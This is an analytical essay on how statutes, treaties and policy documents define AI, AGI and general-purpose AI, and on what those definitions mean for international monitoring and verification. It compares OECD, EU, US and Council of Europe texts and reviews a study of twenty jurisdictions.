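# Definitions of AI and AGI for policy analysis and international monitoring

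## What a definition of AI has to do for analysts and for inspectors

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually means computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text or recognising a face. Governments define the term in statutes and draft treaties, companies define related terms in contracts, and researchers define it in textbooks. These definitions differ, even on whether they describe a field of research or a kind of machine.

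John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it was a marketing term even then, covering work on programming languages, neural networks and other problems that had little in common. People now apply it to programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech or match photographs of the same person, and Bender concludes that it refers to no coherent set of technologies. Even if one doubts that the term was marketing, its breadth is a problem for regulators, because a rule about "AI" also covers chess programs unless it exempts them.

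### Models, systems and the arithmetic of training

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are set by training, together with a recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. An AI system is the model plus the software and other components people need to use it, such as a chat window, a filter or a robot arm. One model can be part of hundreds of systems, so a rule about models may bind different companies than a rule about systems.

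Training sets a model's parameters. The computer runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model gets most of its training by predicting the next piece of text. Post-training is further training, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the changes to its parameters. Post-training can change a model's abilities substantially, so a test done beforehand is a poor guide to the finished model.

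All of this is arithmetic, and engineers count it. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of such steps that went into a model. (Chip speed, confusingly, comes in FLOP per second.) An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of these steps in parallel. Nvidia's H100, at roughly 10^15 a second, has become a yardstick, and analysts state the capacity of a data centre in "H100-equivalents". Suppose 10,000 of these chips run for 90 days, about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of their rated speed:

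10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the 10^25 FLOP at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The EU figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A thousand chips would reach the same total in about two and a half years, in a much smaller building.

### Describing, regulating, watching

A definition of AI may have to describe a field, set the scope of a law, or specify what a monitor should look for. A statistician who counts AI research papers needs only a description of the field, and a few misclassified papers do little harm. In a law, the definition can decide whether someone in a borderline case is fined. A monitor has to detect what the definition covers, often from a distance and often without the owner's help.

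Monitoring here means continuously gathering information about AI activity, whether or not an agreement is in force. Verification is narrower and means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping a stated rule. A monitor can work with a hunch about what is important, but a verifier needs a rule specific enough that compliance has a yes-or-no answer, and a way to find that answer.

The U.S. legal definition of AI describes the technology well but is of almost no use to monitors. In *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, Congress defined AI as a "machine-based system" that can, given objectives set by people, produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had published the same definition in 2019. It covers both chess programs and chatbots, and it has not become outdated.

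An inspector outside a windowless building full of processors can estimate the electricity supply, look at the cooling equipment and count the lorries. The owner may be training a language model or rendering an animated film, and the statutory definition does not help the inspector tell which, because human-defined objectives cannot be observed from outside. Going inside would help less than one might hope, because the definition also covers ordinary software such as spam filters.

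A government can change the term without changing the definition, as the US did in autumn 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an order that, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order applies to websites, reports and other non-statutory documents of the executive branch, and that it defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401 already covers. The order therefore changes the name of these systems but not the scope of any law. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, likewise found existing legal definitions unchanged for now. They could still change, because Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had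 60 days to draft a legal definition. That deadline passed in late November, and in December Giella was still giving the old statutory wording.

The renaming mainly causes trouble for people who compare documents. In the industry, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but on a federal web page it may now mean any AI. Some federal pages use both terms, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". An analyst who counts uses of either term will therefore get a wrong answer about American policy.

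### What lawyers require of a definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) gives the fullest list of what a legal definition needs. It derives six requirements from EU and US law and grades existing definitions of AI against them. Schuett later revised the paper to cover the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act.

| Requirement | Meaning | Schuett's grade for existing definitions of AI |
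|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusion | The definition leaves out cases that need no regulation | Fail: game-playing programs fall inside |
| No under-inclusion | The definition covers every case that does need regulation | Fail, for some: if AI must "achieve goals", a driverless car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians falls outside |
| Precision | A reader can tell clearly whether a given case falls inside | Fail: many rest on "intelligence", or swap it for "goal" |
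| Understandability | People without expert knowledge can, in principle, apply it | Debatable: the words look familiar, but their meaning is unclear |
| Practicability | Deciding a case takes little effort and only information that is typically available | Debatable: a court cannot hold a Turing test for every case |
| Flexibility | The definition survives technical progress | Pass: some are decades old |

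The requirements do not all have the same legal force. An over-inclusive definition violates the EU principle of proportionality, which bars a measure from going further than its purpose requires. Precision and understandability come from the principle of legal certainty and its American counterpart, the vagueness doctrine. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute is invalid if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. Practicability and flexibility are only good drafting practice. Schuett concedes that the grades are subjective and that other jurisdictions may need a different list of requirements.

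Based on these grades, Schuett advises regulators not to use the bare term "AI" to define a rule's scope. Schuett argues that better drafting would not solve the problem, because the term will always cover systems with very different risks. Schuett answers the objection that courts already manage with many vague legal terms by saying that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to solve it. This last point seems weaker, because judges decide each case on its facts, which may be a better way to settle a fuzzy boundary. Schuett acknowledges that lawyers from common-law countries tend to think so.

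The Commission's 2021 proposal contained a single definition of AI, which Schuett calls an "empty shell" because its scope depended on two annexes, one listing technical approaches and the other high-risk applications. Legislators dropped the list of techniques before they adopted the Act. Schuett would have regulators start from the risk they want to reduce and identify its causes, which can lie in how a system is made, what it is used for, or what it can do. Combining these factors narrows a rule's scope. For example, a rule could cover only facial recognition systems that police use and that developers trained on labelled examples (supervised learning).

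Schuett gives all three kinds of element full marks for practicability, and says, for instance, that information about a system's technical approach is "easy to obtain". This is reasonable for a domestic regulator, who can demand documents and fine a company that refuses, but close to false for a monitor looking at another country's laboratory. Schuett has in mind the information "typically available" to courts, companies and domestic agencies. A definition for international use also needs at least one element that leaves a trace an outsider can find, which is not among the six properties.

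### Five scope triggers

A scope trigger is the feature that brings something under a rule. There are five kinds:

- A written description: the American statute's "machine-based system".
- A quantitative threshold: more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.
- A use: San Francisco and Boston barred their own authorities from using facial recognition for law enforcement.
- A type of output: a duty to label synthetic video, whatever program made it.
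- A designation: an authority puts a named model or company on a list.

These triggers differ in how much an outsider can see. Output is visible once someone publishes it, and use is often visible once a system is operating in public, but by then the system already exists. An authority can designate only something it already knows about. A threshold is the trigger most closely tied to physical objects, since chips and electricity limit how many operations a site can have performed, though an outsider cannot tell from them what the operations were for. Something may meet a written description without showing any outward sign of it. Drafters often combine triggers, and whether anyone can check the rule may then depend on the least visible one.

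### Where "AGI" came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. It is a stronger idea than general-purpose AI (GPAI), the term in EU law for AI that can do many different tasks, well or badly. The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race that nuclear deterrence could not contain. Gubrud defined AGI as a system that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as it can take a person's place in work such as running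 a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

Hardly anyone noticed when Gubrud used the term. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which they thought too controversial. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for a better title, and the researcher Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The word "General" bothered Goertzel because no real intelligence is good at everything. Gubrud's earlier use of the term came to light around 2005, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). In this Chinese commentary, Legg recalls that the group responded to the stranger who claimed the term with, more or less, "who are you?"

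Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning has since slipped. *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists Gubrud's definition alongside several others. OpenAI's requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while others require $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%. An outsider could in principle check profits and growth in published accounts, but only after the AGI had been at work for some time. Gubrud's definition usefully covers any technical route, but it also gives an outsider nothing to observe, at least until the machine is doing work such as running a mine.

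Schuett doubts that anyone can define the generality of AGI precisely enough for a law, and suggests regulating abilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement ("an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance"). Read literally, this definition covers a chess program that learns by playing against itself.

Gubrud grants that people easily dismiss a ban on using the new manufacturing technology in weapons work as unverifiable. But other countries can check a promise not to build huge quantities of arms, or the facilities for making them, if they may keep monitoring equipment on the territory concerned. Inspectors would look for those arms and facilities rather than for AGI, so the description of what to inspect is separate from the description of the danger. It is much less clear whether advanced AI requires anything comparably bulky.

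### Alternative and undeclared programmes

Large clusters of AI chips are the obvious thing for inspectors to monitor, because they are bulky and the leading language models are trained on them. This works as long as everyone develops AI this way. METR notes that some people expect a few more years of scaling up to produce AGI, while others think it needs fundamentally new approaches. Here, an alternative AI programme is an organised effort to build highly capable AI by a technical route other than training large language models on large clusters of AI chips. An undeclared programme is an AI effort, using any technique, that a party to an agreement should have reported but did not.

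An AI system can be alternative, undeclared, both or neither. The two terms are easy to confuse because both suggest a secret laboratory with a strange machine. A university institute that builds brain-like hardware and publishes every result is working on alternative AI but hiding nothing. A company that trains an ordinary language model in a data centre its government left off the list is doing undeclared work with conventional technology. A state laboratory's system could be both, if its design is unusual and nobody has reported it as the agreement requires. A well-known company's flagship model, reported on time, is neither.

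Ordinary and alternative programmes also require different kinds of monitoring. Someone looking for an ordinary undeclared programme knows what it looks like and has to locate it from signs such as missing chips or a power contract with no obvious customer. An alternative programme's location may be listed on the institute's website, and the hard part is recognising that the work belongs in the category.

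An AI programme counts as undeclared only if the agreement required its declaration, and the agreement's definition of AI determines which programmes that requirement covers. If a treaty requires reports only on training runs above a certain number of FLOP, a laboratory that reaches similar abilities with a hundredth of the computation has no duty to report, and a verifier would have to record that the laboratory's government is complying.

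## The OECD definition of an AI system and the laws that adopted it

Many AI laws share a definition with the OECD, whose member countries agreed on a first version in May 2019 and a revised one in November 2023. Both versions are part of a non-binding recommendation. The drafters began work in 2018 and, according to the OECD's *What is AI?* (2024), defined "AI system" instead of "AI" because a system is more tangible. They also acknowledge that no clear line separates AI from other software. For example, optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into text, still uses textbook AI methods, but most people no longer think of it as AI.

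The 2023 text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, but they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. A second sentence adds that systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

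### What changed in 2023

The OECD definition has kept the term "machine-based" from its 2019 version, and the term excludes very little. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interprets the same term in EU law, counts quantum computers as machines, and even biological systems if they can compute. A system that runs on brain-like hardware, whether built or grown, would therefore not fall outside the definition because of its hardware.

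The biggest change is that objectives no longer have to be "human-defined", as they did in the 2019 definition. The OECD removed the phrase because objectives may be only implicit in the rules people give a system, and because some systems can learn new ones. ChatGPT, for example, acquired its objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly through reinforcement learning from people's feedback on its answers, rather than through direct programming. Under the old wording, a developer could have argued that such a model was not AI because no human had defined its objectives, and that argument would get stronger as models set more of their own goals.

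Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face argues in *Lineage Entries*, by Custis, Walker and colleagues, that the change made the definition worse. She says that neither regulators nor developers can tell what an "implicit objective" is, and that the new text leaves out the people who build the system. The OECD's 2024 explanation does recognize their role, since it traces every system's objectives back to a person who started its development. Mitchell is right that the new phrase is vague, but covering too much seems less harmful than using a clearer phrase that might exempt the most autonomous systems.

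The word "infers" was also new, and most disputes about simple software are over what it means. Engineers normally use "inference" for running a finished model, such as one that takes the pixels of a photograph and produces the label "cat". The OECD also uses the word for the building phase, when a developer derives the model from data. Mitchell objects that ordinary readers take "infer" to mean thinking, and that rule-based programs such as the early chatbot ELIZA do not infer in either the everyday or the technical sense.

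The drafters added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although they regard content as a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. They replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones because virtual environments are real too. They also added adaptiveness, meaning that a system can keep changing while in use, as when a speech recogniser adjusts to its owner's voice. A regulator's safety findings at deployment may therefore no longer hold once the system has adapted, as the OECD points out, and the findings of a single inspection could become outdated in the same way.

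### Europe's two versions

The OECD and the EU influenced each other's definitions, so it is a little misleading to say that Europe adopted the OECD's text. The OECD wanted its revised definition to align with rules under discussion in the EU and Japan. While the AI Act was under negotiation, Karathanasis (2023) found the revised definition still close to the European Parliament's draft wording for the Act, apart from the terms "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness".

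The EU put its final definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. A month later the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, which defines AI systems in Article 2.

| Element | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) | Convention, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
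| Operation | "make" outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence" in place of "can influence" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems "vary in their levels" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | As OECD 2023 |
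| Adaptiveness | Absent | Systems vary in it | A system "may exhibit" it | As OECD 2023 |

The EU kept the 2019 phrase about autonomy, which the OECD had dropped because it might seem to describe one system whose autonomy changes over time, and moved it into the main sentence. The European Commission reads the phrase as a necessary condition, so a system that people operate entirely by hand is not AI. This condition excludes few systems, because any program that produces an output nobody specified exactly has enough autonomy. Adaptiveness is optional, because the EU definition says only that a system "may" exhibit it. It is hard to imagine a case that would depend on the convention's phrase "may influence".

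The more important difference is the convention's scope, set out in Article 3. The article excludes national defence and does not require governments to apply the convention to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An unreleased model in a military laboratory is therefore an AI system under Article 2, but the convention imposes no duties on anyone who works on it, even though a monitor would be particularly interested in that laboratory.

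The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

### Two American definitions

Congress has not updated section 9401 of the U.S. Code to match the OECD's 2023 revision, so the U.S. definition still refers to "human-defined" objectives. When Congress copied the 2019 text, it left out the OECD's sentence on autonomy and added one describing how an AI system perceives an environment, turns those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to formulate options. Nathan Walker, also in *Lineage Entries*, argues that the U.S. definition covers generative AI because generating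 text depends on prediction. Walker would still like Congress to add the word "generate" in case someone argues otherwise.

Before section 9401, Congress had defined AI differently in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. That definition has five parts, and anything that fits one of them is AI:

- a system that works in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from data;
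- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning or communication;
- a system meant to think or act like a human, "including cognitive architectures and neural networks";
- a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- a system meant to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that plans and pursues goals.

The same section required the Secretary of Defense to produce another definition by August 2019. That November, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) still described the government as having no official definition of AI.

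Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, thinks this breadth suits a defence department that wants to coordinate many programmes and justify their budgets. New techniques will probably fit at least one of the five parts, but programme managers cannot tell where AI stops. Dalton asks how much human oversight is "significant", and warns that contractors can relabel ordinary automation as AI to get funding. Dalton also notes that the definition does not mention the amount of data or computation.

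The fifth part follows the idea of a rational agent in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, which sorts definitions of AI into four types: thinking like a human, acting like a human, thinking rationally and acting rationally. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) uses these types to compare how researchers and policy documents define AI. It reports two 2019 surveys, of 98 and 86 AI researchers. In the first, 93% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that the voice assistant Siri was AI, compared with 80% for automated licence-plate readers, 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and none for binoculars.

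Only 18 researchers wrote their own definition, and 72% of these definitions were of the rational types. This is weak evidence, especially because the two people who classified the definitions initially agreed on only 56% of them. But in the second survey, 65% of researchers preferred a rational definition when choosing among four ready-made ones. Krafft and colleagues then read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations. Fifteen gave no definition, and 57% of the definitions in the rest compared machines with people.

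"Defining AI in Policy versus Practice" (2020) raised the concern that definitions comparing AI to people would direct regulators towards hypothetical human-like machines and away from the licence-plate readers that police already used. It recommended the OECD's 2019 definition, partly because that text made clear that humans set an AI system's goals. The OECD removed that wording in 2023. The AI Act, the convention and section 9401 are consistent with the rest of the paper's advice, since they all define AI without comparing it to people.

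### The simple systems that the Commission excludes

The European Commission approved a draft of its guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and issued the final text on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 3(1) means. They rely heavily on recital 12, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, which distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems". According to the recital, a system can be built to infer through machine learning or through "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which people encode facts and rules and the program derives conclusions from them.

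The Commission then excludes four groups of systems. The first is systems that improve or approximate well-established mathematical methods, and the Commission gives linear and logistic regression as examples. The second is basic data processing, such as a database query or an ordinary spreadsheet. The third is classical heuristics, which are problem-solving rules of thumb. The fourth is simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average.

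The Commission's reasoning about regression is not very convincing. It concedes that regression models can infer but thinks they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats their long use as a sign of this. Yet it defines basic data processing as involving no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, and a regression model learns from data. Long use is also a strange test, because a lender can use an old formula to refuse an applicant as easily as a new one.

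The exclusions do solve a problem with the OECD definition. Mitchell complains that it covers traditional physics-based weather forecasts, which hardly anyone calls AI. The Commission excludes weather models from the EU definition even when they use machine learning to speed up the physics calculations.

### A regression, a chess engine and an expert system

Three old kinds of program show how far the texts differ in practice. The Commission's guidelines cover all three, while the other entries are interpretations of the wording.

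| Program | OECD 2023 | AI Act, with the guidelines | U.S. Code, section 9401 | Section 238(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | In | Out | Probably in | In |
| Minimax chess engine | In | Out | Probably in | In |
| Rule-based expert system | In | Usually in | Doubtful | In |

Suppose an estate agent's program estimates a house's price from its floor area:

estimated price = a + b × area

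The program uses past sales to choose the a and b that minimize the sum of (actual price − estimated price)². It has an explicit objective, derives a model from data, and makes a prediction that can influence a seller's asking price. It therefore meets the OECD definition, which the OECD describes as covering both simple and complex systems. It also meets the wording of Article 3(1), and only the Commission's guidelines exclude it. The only doubt under section 9401 is whether reading a table of sales counts as perceiving an environment. Section 238(g) covers anything that learns from data and improves.

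A classical chess engine does not learn. It lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, then scores the resulting positions with a formula that a programmer wrote. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. This procedure is called minimax. The OECD discusses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, as an AI system that found good moves mostly by reasoning about future play. Mitchell cites the same machine as an AI system that cannot be said to infer. The Commission gives minimax chess programs as an example of systems outside the definition, although it elsewhere lists search methods among the AI techniques. An engine that had learned by playing against itself would meet the definition, but someone who saw only the moves might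 not be able to tell which kind of engine was playing.

The expert system contains rules that doctors wrote, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", and chains them together to reach a diagnosis. The OECD treats its objectives as implicit in the rules. The Commission gives early medical expert systems as a leading example of knowledge-based AI, but it also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. Presumably the program must draw conclusions from its rules to count as AI, because recital 12 excludes systems that merely execute rules written by people. Section 9401 fits the program badly because it refers to automated analysis, and people built this model by hand. Section 238(g) easily covers the program as a system that solves a task requiring human-like cognition.

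American officials have also narrowed section 238(g), through guidance for federal agencies that use this definition. The guidance excludes systems whose behaviour comes only from human-defined rules, but it does not let agencies exclude a system for being too simple. An American agency would therefore count the regression as AI, which the European Commission does not, and could exclude the expert system, which the Commission usually counts.

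### What a shared wording is worth to a monitor

The common wording still lets a lawyer compare the duties in the AI Act and the convention without first working out what each means by an AI system. Because the definition does not depend on any particular technique, it also covers alternative AI programmes, which a definition built around neural networks might miss.

But the OECD definition does not refer to scale or ability. Fitting the house-price line to 1,000 past sales takes fewer than 10,000 arithmetic operations. Training a model at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold takes more than 10^21 times as many, yet both count as AI systems. A monitor who applied the definition literally would have to list millions of programs and would have no basis for choosing which to examine first.

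The OECD can fairly reply that it never meant the definition to set the scope of regulation by itself. The OECD (2024) explained, when it published a memorandum on the new text, that the definition is meant to settle what counts as an AI system for the recommendation. Governments remain free to make their own regulatory choices and may need extra criteria to narrow it. Starting with a broad definition also makes sense because a simple system can do harm, for instance when an agency uses it to decide who receives public benefits.

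Legislators have added such criteria. According to the Commission, the AI Act imposes no obligations for the vast majority of AI systems, and the Act defines general-purpose AI models separately, in Article 3(63). Colorado's legislature copied the OECD's wording almost exactly in 2024 but aimed its law at systems that help decide matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Two laws can therefore share a definition and regulate almost entirely different things, so comparing them requires comparing the added criteria, which the OECD did not standardise.

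Criteria about jobs and housing do little to help analysts monitor a foreign laboratory. In June 2026, Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed that the Pentagon set up a group of analysts to track China's progress towards AGI. The amendment would keep section 238's definition of AI and add a definition of AGI based on matching human experts in fields such as cyber offence and weapons-related science. It would also have the department define tiers of AGI to guide what its intelligence agencies collect.

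## General-purpose AI as defined in twenty jurisdictions

Legislators who find the OECD definition too broad can narrow it to models that do many different tasks. The EU did so in the AI Act, which gave "general-purpose AI" its legal meaning, and other governments have since written their own definitions. The working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) collects 52 definitions, including the EU's, and compares the rules one provision at a time. It shows that there are at least five defensible answers to how many of these governments regulate general-purpose AI.

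### A model and the systems built on it

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The article mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting one part of it from another, but only as an example. In principle, the definition therefore also covers equally general models developed by other methods.

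Under Article 3(66) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI system is based on a general-purpose AI model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes". The European Commission counts even an interface as a system component, so an AI agent will typically be a system containing a general-purpose model. If an accounting firm builds the language model behind ChatGPT into a program that only checks invoices, the program contains a general-purpose model but is not a general-purpose system, because it serves one purpose.

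The distinction between a model and a system helps to decide which companies have to comply, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU, of the twenty jurisdictions, makes it in binding law. Half of the 52 definitions describe a model, and four describe a system in the EU's sense. Eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model, and another eight refer only to "AI" or "technology", so a developer cannot tell whether the rule applies to training, deployment or both.

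Article 3(63) also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, an exception that the EU AI Act's *Recital 100* page reproduces in full. An unreleased model in a laboratory is therefore not a "general-purpose AI model" in EU law, however general it is. The Council of Europe's convention exempts most such research too, but in a separate article on scope, not in the definition, as the EU does.

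According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service has usually placed the model on the market. Purely internal use can be exempt from this rule, but only if the model carries no systemic risk. The Act therefore covers a model with systemic risk once a company uses it in its own business, but not while the company is still training and testing it.

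### How the mapping was done

Schwab and colleagues chose what they call AI middle powers, meaning jurisdictions that influence how people use and regulate AI but host no frontier developer. They count a company as a frontier developer if it had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are borderline cases, because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models, but with less computation. The sample is the EU, France, Germany, the UK, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. It leaves out the United States and China.

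Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, and did not accept summaries or news reports. They looked for "instruments", meaning statutes, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills. An instrument qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised kind of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions dealt with risks specific to such models. Losing control of an AI system always counted as such a risk, as did AI that significantly helps someone to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A definition of AI in general did not count, so the study excluded the Council of Europe's convention. The researchers found 101 qualifying instruments.

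From these, the researchers extracted 382 provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models or systems, setting prohibitions and monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents.

Schwab and colleagues also recorded 205 confirmed absences. In most databases, an empty cell can mean either that a government has no such rule or that nobody looked. They recorded an absence only after searching every type of source with a fixed set of terms and having an outside expert review the results without pointing to anything further. They marked incomplete searches "coverage uncertain". They found nothing for South Africa in any of the four areas, because the only candidate, a draft national AI policy, was withdrawn in April 2026. They concede that someone with more resources or better command of a language might overturn some of these findings.

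For the definitions, they drew up six dimensions of generality:

- large scale, in parameters or training compute;
- the ability to perform a variety of tasks;
- training on vast amounts of unlabelled data;
- use as a foundation for other AI systems;
- advanced performance;
- potentially high impact, because of market reach and risk.

They also coded the scope trigger in each definition.

### Precise where it matters least

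Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition. The exceptions are Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. But only 42 of the 101 instruments define the class of AI they address, so a government often has a definition in one document and its rules in another.

Fifteen of the seventeen set the scope by a written description, by the type of output, or by both. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical trigger based on training compute and a power to designate models. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can align a number or a register, but that alignment "has no target" where scope depends entirely on whether a description fits. This seems too strong, because dozens of governments have aligned on the OECD's description of an AI system and could do the same for general-purpose AI. They could not easily ensure that everyone applied the description in the same way.

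Of the 52 definitions, only 8 define "general-purpose AI", while 27 define "generative AI". Eighteen address none of the six dimensions because they define generative AI purely by what it produces, such as text or images. All the definitions from Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan are of this kind. Being general-purpose and generating content are different properties, and a system can have either without the other. Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI would cover a small tool that writes birthday poems, but not a model that could operate any robot in a factory without producing any content. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues add that not all generative AI is built on foundation models, the large pre-trained models that people adapt to many uses. They would define a foundation model by its general-purpose capabilities, measured with standardised evaluations.

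The most common dimension is training on vast unlabelled data, which appears in 22 definitions. Fewer than a third of the definitions mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. That ability matters more for monitoring, because training on unlabelled data is a feature of how companies build today's language models. A system that reached the same breadth through training in simulations could fall outside a definition that required such data.

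Binding instruments define general-purpose AI less often than other instruments do. Only 5 of the 20 binding instruments define it (25%), compared with 37 of the other 81 (46%). The five are the AI Act, South Korea's Framework Act and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a resolution governing Brazil's courts. Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions are most precise where precision has the least consequence.

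The pattern is plausible, but it rests on so few cases that four more definitions in binding law would eliminate it. One of the five, the Brazilian resolution, is doubtful because the paper's own bibliography labels it soft law, meaning guidance without full legal force. Some binding laws also do not need the definition. A criminal ban on faked sexual images has to define the images but not the type of model that made them, whereas a law requiring developers to test their models has to specify which models it covers.

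### Seventeen, sixteen, eleven, five or one

Suppose a minister asks how many of these twenty jurisdictions govern general-purpose AI. The answer depends on what counts as governing it.

| Test | Number that pass | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| At least one instrument, of any legal force, defines general-purpose AI or a recognised kind of it | 17 | Peru, South Africa, Switzerland |
| There is at least one provision in at least three of the four areas, counting guidance and unpassed bills | 16 | Nigeria |
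| There is at least one provision in all four areas, counting EU law for France and Germany | 11 | Canada, Chile, Israel, Taiwan, United Arab Emirates |
| There is more than one provision in every area | 5 | France, Germany, India, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea |
| Binding law that applies across the economy covers all four areas | 1 | Australia, Brazil, Japan, United Kingdom |

Any of these numbers could appear under the same headline. Chile is among the sixteen only because of a bill that has been before its legislature since 2024. Japan is among the five, although it has no binding law on general-purpose AI.

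The table does not rank the jurisdictions. South Korea drops out before Japan because its only provision on incident reporting is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, yet it is the only jurisdiction outside the EU with binding legal duties for the providers of these models. Peru drops out at the first step because it has no definition, but it has a binding criminal statute. If the minister asked instead which jurisdictions have any binding provision of their own, the list would have ten, including Peru but not Japan.

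Even a document's legal force does not reliably predict what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", which they could not have learned from the documents.

The counts are also less reliable than they look, because small slips in the draft can easily change them by one or two. The abstract gives sixteen for the second test, but the conclusion gives fifteen. The difference may be Taiwan, which has evaluation rules according to the paper's table of findings but none according to its text. France and Germany pass the third test through EU law but fail the fourth, although the same EU law would also satisfy that test. The abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the section on evaluation cites Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act as such a duty.

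### Counting policies, laws and bills

Most people who compare countries use an inventory such as the OECD AI Policy Navigator, where Schwab and colleagues also began, rather than reading 101 instruments. The OECD describes it as a living repository from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and official contact points in those countries help to update it. An entry records details such as the initiative's type, status and starting year, and whether it is binding. These details help users find documents, but they do not show which duties a document imposes, or on whom.

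The entries also include initiatives that are not rules, such as the OECD's own AI observatory. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* found blank entries and duplicates in the database that the Navigator replaced, including two entries for Argentina's national AI plan. Counting entries is much like using the loosest test in the table, except that an entry doesn't have to define anything.

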